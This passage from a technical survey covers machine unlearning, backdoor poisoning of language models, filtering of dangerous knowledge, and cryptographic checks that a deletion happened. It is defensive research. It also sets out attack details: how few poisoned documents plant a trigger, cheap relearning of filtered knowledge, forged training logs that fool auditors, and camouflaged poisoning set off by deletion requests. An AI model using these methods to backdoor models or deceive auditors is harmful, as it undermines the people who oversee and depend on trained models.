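In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) improved on SSD by making its parameter selection less sensitive to extreme values and searching automatically for suitable settings. They poisoned between 0.2% and 2% of two image datasets and gave each method anywhere from one poisoned sample to all of them. On average, the new version undid 93.7% of the poisoning, compared with 83.4% for SSD and 40.7% for retraining. The average loss of accuracy fell from 5.7 points with SSD to 1.4 with the new version. For a simple backdoor, a developer with an incomplete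 list of poisoned samples may do better to edit the model than to retrain it.

An attacker may need only a few hundred documents to poison a language model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. Models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger when their training data included 250 of these documents, but none did with 100. The largest models were no better protected, although they had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

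The number of poisoned documents left therefore matters more than the proportion found. If an attacker plants 300 documents and the developer finds 80%, 60 remain, fewer than the 100 that failed in this experiment. If the attacker plants 2,000, finding 80% leaves 400. The threshold will differ for other attacks and models, as the 100 images left in Goel's experiment show.

Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data weakened a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, but slowly and at an unpredictable rate.

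### Finding the rest of it

A provenance record can help developers find poisoned documents even if they look nothing alike. Goel and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to recognise subtle poison from a few examples. But if the known documents came from a website whose domain an attacker had bought, the developer can find and discard everything else from that site. Tools such as OriginBlame could do the same for one contributor's work.

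The search will miss poison from unrelated sites, or from a source that someone left out of the record.

Sometimes the developer knows that the model misbehaved but hasn't found any of the poisoned data. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to find it, starting from one image that the model got wrong. The software estimates how much each training example contributed to the mistake. It then alters the image in various ways, such as blurring or rotating it, pairs it with a random label, and repeats the estimate. The influence of poisoned examples falls sharply, while that of clean examples usually doesn't. The software flags examples whose influence falls after nearly every alteration, and the developer removes them and retrains the model.

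In tests with three kinds of attack, this method led to better repairs than five other detection methods. But it needs the entire training set, including poison nobody has identified yet, and the tests used only about 50,000 images. A developer could perhaps use it on a smaller sample of web data to find one poisoned document, then use the source record to find the others. Neither step would be possible if the developer had already deleted the training data.

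### Backdoor removal without the samples

Developers who no longer have the poisoned documents may still be able to repair the model if they know the trigger. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) presents NEEDLE, a method that compares the model's internal activity on prompts with and without the trigger and finds the direction in which the two differ. NEEDLE then edits the parameters so that the model can no longer produce activity in that direction.

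A simple version of this edit also made the models more willing to answer harmful requests, because the backdoor's direction overlapped with those the models use to refuse. NEEDLE therefore leaves four refusal directions unchanged. On average, it removed backdoors more successfully than the other defences compared, and it reduced the success rate of attacks that inserted malicious code to 0%.

A developer may be able to remove some backdoors without knowing their triggers. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted several backdoors in each of six language models. Each backdoor made the model respond to three unusual words by switching language, changing the mood of the text, writing everything in capitals or lower case, or producing a fixed sentence. The team then trained each model to ignore one trigger by inserting it into 1% of a set of ordinary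 web texts and leaving the normal continuation after it. This took 20 training steps and about 84 million tokens.

In one version of Meta's Llama 3.1, removing the trigger for German, capitals or lower case also disabled the trigger for French. The same amount of training on text without triggers left the backdoors working, so forgetting doesn't explain the result. But triggers for fixed sentences, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly still worked after other kinds of trigger were removed.

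Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a defence on tool-using models that had a hidden backdoor, such as transferring money when a certain place name appeared. They planted a second backdoor of their own in each model, then trained the model to ignore it. Planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. In some other cases, the old trigger began to set off the new action.

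Removing the planted backdoor then disabled most of the original backdoors that had survived. When the team trained the model to carry on with the user's task, the original attack worked less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs. When the team instead trained it to announce that it had seen the trigger and refuse the malicious instruction, the attack stayed below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. Traces of the original trigger remained in the model's internal activity even when it behaved normally.

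These results weaken the argument that a repair always requires the poisoned samples. But a defender who doesn't know the original trigger can't directly tell whether the repair worked. Huang and colleagues could check because they had planted the backdoor themselves. A developer would want to keep one poisoned sample, or at least a record of the trigger, for this test.

Running such a defence on every model as a precaution would also reduce accuracy. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, tested eight defences on image models trained on data with almost no poison. Seven reduced accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.7 percentage points, and the eighth usually ruined the model. Some of the accuracy lost in published repairs is therefore not caused by removing poison.

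### Dangerous knowledge

Developers can filter a harmful topic out of the data before training or try to suppress the model's knowledge of it afterwards. Researchers compare the two approaches with relearning tests, in which they train the model on that topic and measure how much text it needs to learn or relearn it. Resistance to relearning matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter.

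In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed any document with at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. The models trained on filtered data answered questions related to biological threats much worse than a model trained on unfiltered data, but did about as well on other subjects.

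The team compared data filtering with circuit breaking, which alters a finished model's internal activity when it processes dangerous material. Both worked at first. After further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while filtering remained effective. The filtered models also withstood up to 305 million tokens of training on the dangerous topic better than the models with circuit breaking alone.

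A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt or that it finds with a search tool. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, so combining it with filtering gave broader protection. No combination stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information in the prompt.

The protection is also cheap to break. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the 305-million-token attack would now cost less than $100 in computing time. They ran their own tests on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Filtering out viral proteins made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting those proteins. Further training on the missing sequences restored the ability, at a cost of about $80 for the largest model, which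 has 3 billion parameters. An attacker would also need the sequences and enough skill to use them.

More precise filtering helps somewhat. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens on a topic instead of whole documents. This preserved more of the model's other knowledge for the same reduction in unwanted knowledge, and became more effective as models grew. They still call filtering "a blunt instrument" and advise against making it the only safeguard.

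The newest results come from Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, who used the removed documents to make filtering stronger. They took medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and filtered out the most medical fifth of the training data. After every 50 steps of ordinary training on the rest, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the medical documents they had removed. They then counted how many tokens of medical research papers each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. These are the results for a model with about a billion parameters:

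| Method | Tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 100,000 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 150,000 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents, with gradient ascent during training | 2.09 million |

Gradient ascent had ruined Pawelczyk's image model, but it did little harm to general performance when Glarou and Jaggi spread it through all of training. The benefit also grew with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of what the model had trained on, so a determined attacker could still catch up with little training.

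The 100,000 tokens for plain filtering are also hard to compare with the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two tests measured different things. A model might learn to predict the wording of medical papers long before it can answer difficult questions about their contents.

### Repair first, delete afterwards

Whether a developer can delete bad data before repairing a model depends on the method:

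| Method | Does it need the bad data? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining or SISA | Only a way to identify and exclude it | The remaining data |
| Gradient descent | No | The remaining data |
| Gradient ascent | Yes | Nothing |
| SCRUB, SSD and *Potion* | Yes, though for some backdoors a few samples are enough | The remaining data |
| *Δ-Influence* | Yes, within the full training set | One example of the misbehaviour |
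| NEEDLE | No | The trigger |
| Removing another backdoor (Bouger, Huang) | No | One known trigger, which the developer can plant |
| *DETER* | Yes, during training | The filtered training data |

A developer that finds poisoned data should first move the sample from the training set to quarantine. The developer can then use the source record to look for related documents, identify the models trained on them, repair those models and test them with the trigger. It should delete the sample only after repairing or retiring every affected model.

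When the removed documents contain dangerous knowledge, the developer may want to keep them for training its next model. They need better protection than an ordinary archive gets, because together they are a ready-made collection of the most dangerous material.

When pages contain someone's personal data, the developer has less time to try to make the model unlearn them before deleting them, because the GDPR requires erasure without undue delay. Once the pages are deleted, the developer can't rerun the unlearning later with a better method.

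A developer generally can't lawfully run unlearning on child abuse images. It could retrain the model without them, but the new model might still generate similar images by combining what it learned from legal ones.

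## Can deletion be checked without keeping what was deleted?

An outsider can sometimes check that a developer retrained a model without a particular document, even after the developer has destroyed the document. The developer keeps only a hash, and the person who asked for the deletion keeps a copy of their own data. So far researchers have shown this only for tiny models, and no such check can rule out that another copy of the document still exists.

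Checks are needed because developers have reasons to cheat. Retraining is expensive, and the deleted data may have made the model better.

### Why the model can't settle it

If a developer says it has deleted someone's page and retrained its model, an auditor could check the new model for traces of the page. Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, compared image models from four unlearning methods with models retrained without the data to be forgotten (the forget set), and could tell them apart. Such a test could catch a developer who claimed to have retrained but used an unlearning method instead. But the auditor would need the forget set, which the developer was supposed to destroy. A model that passes may also still contain traces, as Pawelczyk and colleagues found with their noise test.

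Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, go further. They argue that nobody can prove unlearning from a model's parameters, because training with or without a given example can produce the same ones. Each training step depends only on the average effect of a batch of examples, and different batches can have the same average. Take the toy model from the previous section, which moves halfway towards its examples, and give it two at a time:

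```
batch of 10 and 40 (average 25):   5 → 15
batch of 20 and 30 (average 25):   5 → 15
```

If someone asks the developer to remove the 40, it can leave the model alone and claim that it had used 20 and 30.

The auditor could ask for a training log that contains copies of the model saved at regular intervals, called checkpoints, and the batch used between each pair. To check a step, the auditor loads one checkpoint, trains on the stated batch and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The result rarely matches exactly because computers round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so the auditor has to allow a small error.

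Thudi and colleagues used that allowance to forge a log. For each step that had used the unwanted example, they drew many random batches from the remaining data and kept the one whose update came closest to the recorded checkpoint. They tested this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, the distance between the forged and real checkpoints, across all parameters, was about 0.000001. Larger batches made forging easier because their averages vary less.

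They doubted that making the log append-only would help, since the developer could write a second log and claim that it came from retraining. An append-only log would still make this riskier. Outsiders who had the first log's root could see that the "retrained" model had passed through exactly the same checkpoints as the old one, which would almost never happen in an honest run.

A determined developer could avoid this by actually training on the imitation batches, which would produce slightly different checkpoints. That would take at least as much computation as honest retraining, so it would appeal only to a developer who wanted to keep the data's influence. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to check both how the developer produced the model and where the data came from.

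### How close a forgery has to be

Teodora Baluta and colleagues replied in 2023 that forgery is harder than this suggests. They argued that an auditor should accept no error, because the same software, hardware and random seeds give identical results, and they proved that existing forging methods can't reach zero error.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, considered that too strict for an auditor who doesn't have the original hardware. To measure the size of the honest error, they trained four small models, the largest with 5.7 million parameters, repeated the training steps ten times, and compared the differences with those left by forged batches.

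Forgeries that replaced a whole batch had errors at least 10,000 times the largest honest error, or about 100 times in bfloat16, a less precise number format. Replacing a single example was easier, but the errors ranged from close to the honest ones to nearly 100,000 times larger. An example that the model already predicts well barely changes the parameters, so it is easy to swap for another. But few examples are like that early in training, and the forger has to fake every step in which the example appeared.

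An auditor who had measured the honest error would therefore have caught most of these forgeries. *The Measure of Deception* (2025), a mathematical study of which data points can replace one another, also concludes that forgeries are detectable.

The difficulty is choosing the threshold. In one test, repeating a run on the same graphics card gave an error of about 10^-8, while honest runs on two different cards differed by as much as 10^-6. An auditor who set the limit at 10^-8 would reject an honest developer that had used another card. A limit of 10^-6, about the size of the error that Thudi and colleagues achieved, would let a forger's error be a hundred times larger.

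Forgery is probably easier with large language models, because developers commonly train them in the low-precision bfloat16 format and with batches so large that one person's page has little effect on the average gradient. None of these experiments used a model anywhere near that size.

### Proving the retraining

Instead of judging whether a log looks plausible, an auditor could ask for a zero-knowledge proof. This is a cryptographic proof that somebody carried out a calculation correctly, and it doesn't reveal the private inputs. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, built a system of this kind. If the dataset is the four documents A, B, C and D, and C has to go, it works like this:

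1. The developer hashes each document together with an ID for its owner, and publishes commitments to the list of hashes and to the model.
2. It proves that an agreed training procedure, run on the listed documents, produced that model.
3. When C's owner asks for deletion, the developer moves C's hash from the training list to a list of deleted items. That list is a hash chain, and nobody can take anything off it.
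4. The developer updates the model, publishes new commitments, and proves that the agreed unlearning procedure produced the new model and that the two lists have no item in common.
5. It gives C's owner the hashes that link C to the end of the deleted list. The owner hashes their own copy of C and checks that the chain leads to the published value.

The developer has to repeat the proof whenever it trains on new data, so that C can't be added back unnoticed. The developer can destroy C's text after step 4, because the later proofs need only the hash.

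The permanent list of deleted items helps enforce the deletion here. But anyone who can guess C and its owner's ID can hash the guess and check it against the list, unless the developer salted the original hash and left the only copy of the salt with C's owner.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *zkUnlearner*, point out that the list also shows everyone how many items the developer deleted and where they were in the dataset. Their system never changes the original commitment. It adds a hidden switch for each item, set to 1 or 0, and multiplies the item's effect on training by the switch. It combines each new set of switches with the previous one so that a 0 can never change back to 1.

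This hides the deletions well, but each proof appears to recalculate the commitment to the whole original dataset. If so, the developer has to keep the deleted items to make later proofs, so the method is unsuitable when the law requires the developer to destroy them.

Wang and colleagues also address forging. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the developer trained on certain batches, but the developer might have picked them to imitate the deleted data. Their system instead picks the batches with a random number generator that others can check. With 1,024 examples and batches of ten, a cheating developer could otherwise choose from about 3 × 10^23 batches. The generator limits the developer to the 103 or so drawn in each pass through the data.

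Random batches don't help if the dataset contains a near-copy of the deleted item, because training on the copy has almost the same effect. The system can flag such copies by proving how similar their effects on the model are. The developer must then decide whether to remove the copies too, though they may belong to someone who never asked for deletion.

### The cost of a proof

Eisenhofer and colleagues timed their system on a linear regression, one of the simplest models there is, trained on 100 records with ten numbers each. Proving that they had removed ten records and retrained took five minutes, and checking the proof took just under two. Proofs for larger models usually cover less:

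| What the proof covers | Largest model tested | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A whole training run on 100 records (Eisenhofer and colleagues) | A network with 4 hidden neurons | 24 minutes |
| One training step, with deletion switches (Wang and colleagues) | A network with 4 hidden neurons | 0.94 seconds |
| One training step (Kaizen) | An image model with 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds |
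| One training step (*zkDL*) | A network with 10 million parameters | Under 1 second |
| One step of training an adapter (*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*) | An adapter for a language model | 17 to 31 seconds |
| A test score, with no training (Liang and colleagues) | A language model with 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds |

The figures for Kaizen, a 2024 system, come from a comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). At 882 seconds a step, proving a 10,000-step run would take 102 days. *zkDL* (2023) describes a much faster system for a network of similar size, but the networks and the kinds of proof differ, so the times aren't directly comparable. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that developers add to a finished language model. Proving 10,000 steps of adapter training would take about two days at the faster of the two speeds.

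Liang and colleagues reached 13 billion parameters by leaving training out of the proof. The developer commits to a model, the auditor then chooses some test text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. The 131 seconds is the sum of separate measurements of the main operations on 512 tokens. An auditor could use a deleted page as the test text and look for a suspiciously good score, but would need a copy of the page. A good score might also come from a similar page that the developer was allowed to keep.

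Two other options take less computation but require more trust. In the first, an outside auditor repeats the training. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, estimate that this is about 220 times more efficient than a zero-knowledge proof for one image model. The auditor doesn't need the deleted data but sees all the remaining data, and somebody has to pay for the training again. In one of their comparisons, training took 11 seconds and the audit took 13.5.

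The second is trusted hardware like that in Atlas, which can certify that the developer retrained on the reduced dataset. Atlas slowed training only slightly in small tests, so a developer could probably accept the slowdown. The auditor has to trust the chip's maker and assume that nobody has broken into the chip. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier unlearning system built on such hardware, but say it doesn't stop a developer from choosing imitation batches.

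### What a valid proof leaves open

A developer could pass all of these checks and still have the page in a backup or a contractor's folder, or have trained a second model on it without disclosing that. Cryptography can connect a model to a list of data, but it can't detect copies stored elsewhere.

Other gaps are easier to overlook:

- **The same text can return.** Eisenhofer and colleagues identify each record by its owner as well as its contents, so a developer could invent a new owner and add the page again. A log of everything added would show the duplicate, but another person might honestly have submitted the same text.
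- **The cleaned version has a different hash.** A proof that the original web page isn't on the training list says nothing about a trimmed copy. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, found that current systems can't fully verify the stage that turns raw data into training data.
- **The starting model may already know the page.** A proof about an adapter covers only the adapter's training. If the developer trained the underlying model on the page, the proof is still valid.
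- **The public may be using another model.** The developer can prove that it retrained one model and go on serving the old one. Separate proofs can link an answer to a particular model, but Balan and colleagues knew of no system that connected all the stages.
- **The agreed procedure may not work.** Eisenhofer and colleagues could prove a version of gradient ascent in 53 seconds, far faster than retraining, but the proof would be just as valid if gradient ascent had ruined the model or left the poison in place.

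Because of the last gap, the auditor has to approve the unlearning method before accepting proofs that the developer used it. Retraining is the safest method, but proving it takes the most computation.

### Deletion requests as an attack

The person who asks for a deletion may also be dishonest. In 2023, Jimmy Di and colleagues described camouflaged poisoning, in which an attacker plants two sets of examples. One set is poison, and the other cancels its effect, so the model behaves normally and passes its tests. The attacker then asks the developer to delete the second set, which lets the poison take effect.

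A model that simply predicts the average of its examples shows how this works. Suppose three clean examples are 10, the poison is 40 and the camouflage is −20:

```
with the camouflage:      (10 + 10 + 10 + 40 − 20) / 5 = 10
without the camouflage:   (10 + 10 + 10 + 40) / 4 = 17.5
```

A zero-knowledge proof would confirm that the developer has done exactly what the attacker asked. The attack works better the more completely the developer removes the camouflage. Screening new data doesn't help at this point either, because the poison was there from the start. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes similar attacks in which a series of deletion requests switches on a hidden backdoor.

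Other attackers want to waste the developer's money. Some unlearning methods make a quick correction for each deletion and keep a running total of the error this leaves. When the total passes a limit, the developer has to retrain from scratch. In 2022, Neil Marchant and colleagues showed how to design training examples that push the total toward that limit quickly when someone asks for their removal.

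An attacker may not need special examples. If the developer uses SISA, one request to delete a few hundred documents scattered across the data could force the developer to retrain most of its separate models.

### What a log of requests needs

Catching camouflage means comparing what someone deletes with what they leave behind. A list of deleted hashes isn't enough for that. For each request, the developer would need to record:

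- the contributor or website the deleted items came from, and what else from that source is still in the data
- when the items arrived and when the request came in
- the model versions before and after the deletion, with their test results
- the computing time the deletion used, and whether it forced a full retraining

With the first two entries, engineers can see that someone added 200 pages in March and asked in June for exactly half of them to be deleted, and can then inspect the other half. Even if the attacker had used two accounts, the test results might reveal a sudden change in the model, if somebody thought to test for it. The developer should run those tests on a private copy before releasing the updated model. The last entry shows whether a few people are causing most of the expense.

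An append-only log makes these entries harder to dispute, because a developer couldn't later invent a suspicious request to explain a fault in its model, or hide a request it had ignored. But the names of the people involved and the links to their other contributions should be kept in storage that the developer can edit. The permanent entry needs only a request number, a date, a commitment and the hashes of the two model versions.

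### What the change gives away

Even that short entry tells outsiders which two models to compare. In the averaging example, anyone who knows both predictions and the number of examples behind each can work out the deleted value:

```
5 × 10 − 4 × 17.5 = −20
```

Comparing real models before and after a deletion doesn't recover the deleted data so neatly, but it can still reveal whose data was removed. Liu and colleagues describe an attack by Min Chen and colleagues on models that use SISA. The attacker runs the same record through the old and new models and compares the confidence of their predictions. Certain differences suggest that the developer deleted the record from the original training data. Someone whose page was one among billions might therefore become easier to find because they asked for its removal.

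An attacker who has the model's parameters from both before and after the deletion can learn more. Brimhall and colleagues cite work by Hu and colleagues, who used the difference between the two models to recover information about the deleted data itself. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, because people who downloaded the old version can keep it, just as they can keep an old copy of LAION's list.

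Random noise could hide the difference, but it might also make the model much less useful. Brimhall and colleagues set a strict standard, under which nobody could tell an unlearned model from a retrained one. They showed that methods relying on differential privacy, the usual way of adding such noise, could meet this standard only by making the model about as useful as an untrained one. A weaker standard would need less noise.

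A developer can also process many deletions together, so that any change in the model could come from removing the data of any of hundreds of people. But the GDPR doesn't let developers hold requests for long. Grouping also hides an attacker's requests among honest ones, so engineers would have to test suspicious requests separately before combining them with the rest.

Wang and colleagues' hidden switches involve a similar choice, because hiding the number of deletions from the public also hides a sudden burst of them. An independent auditor could read the detailed log in confidence and look for attacks, while the public saw only the log's root. Because the root was public, the developer couldn't show the auditor one log and a court another.
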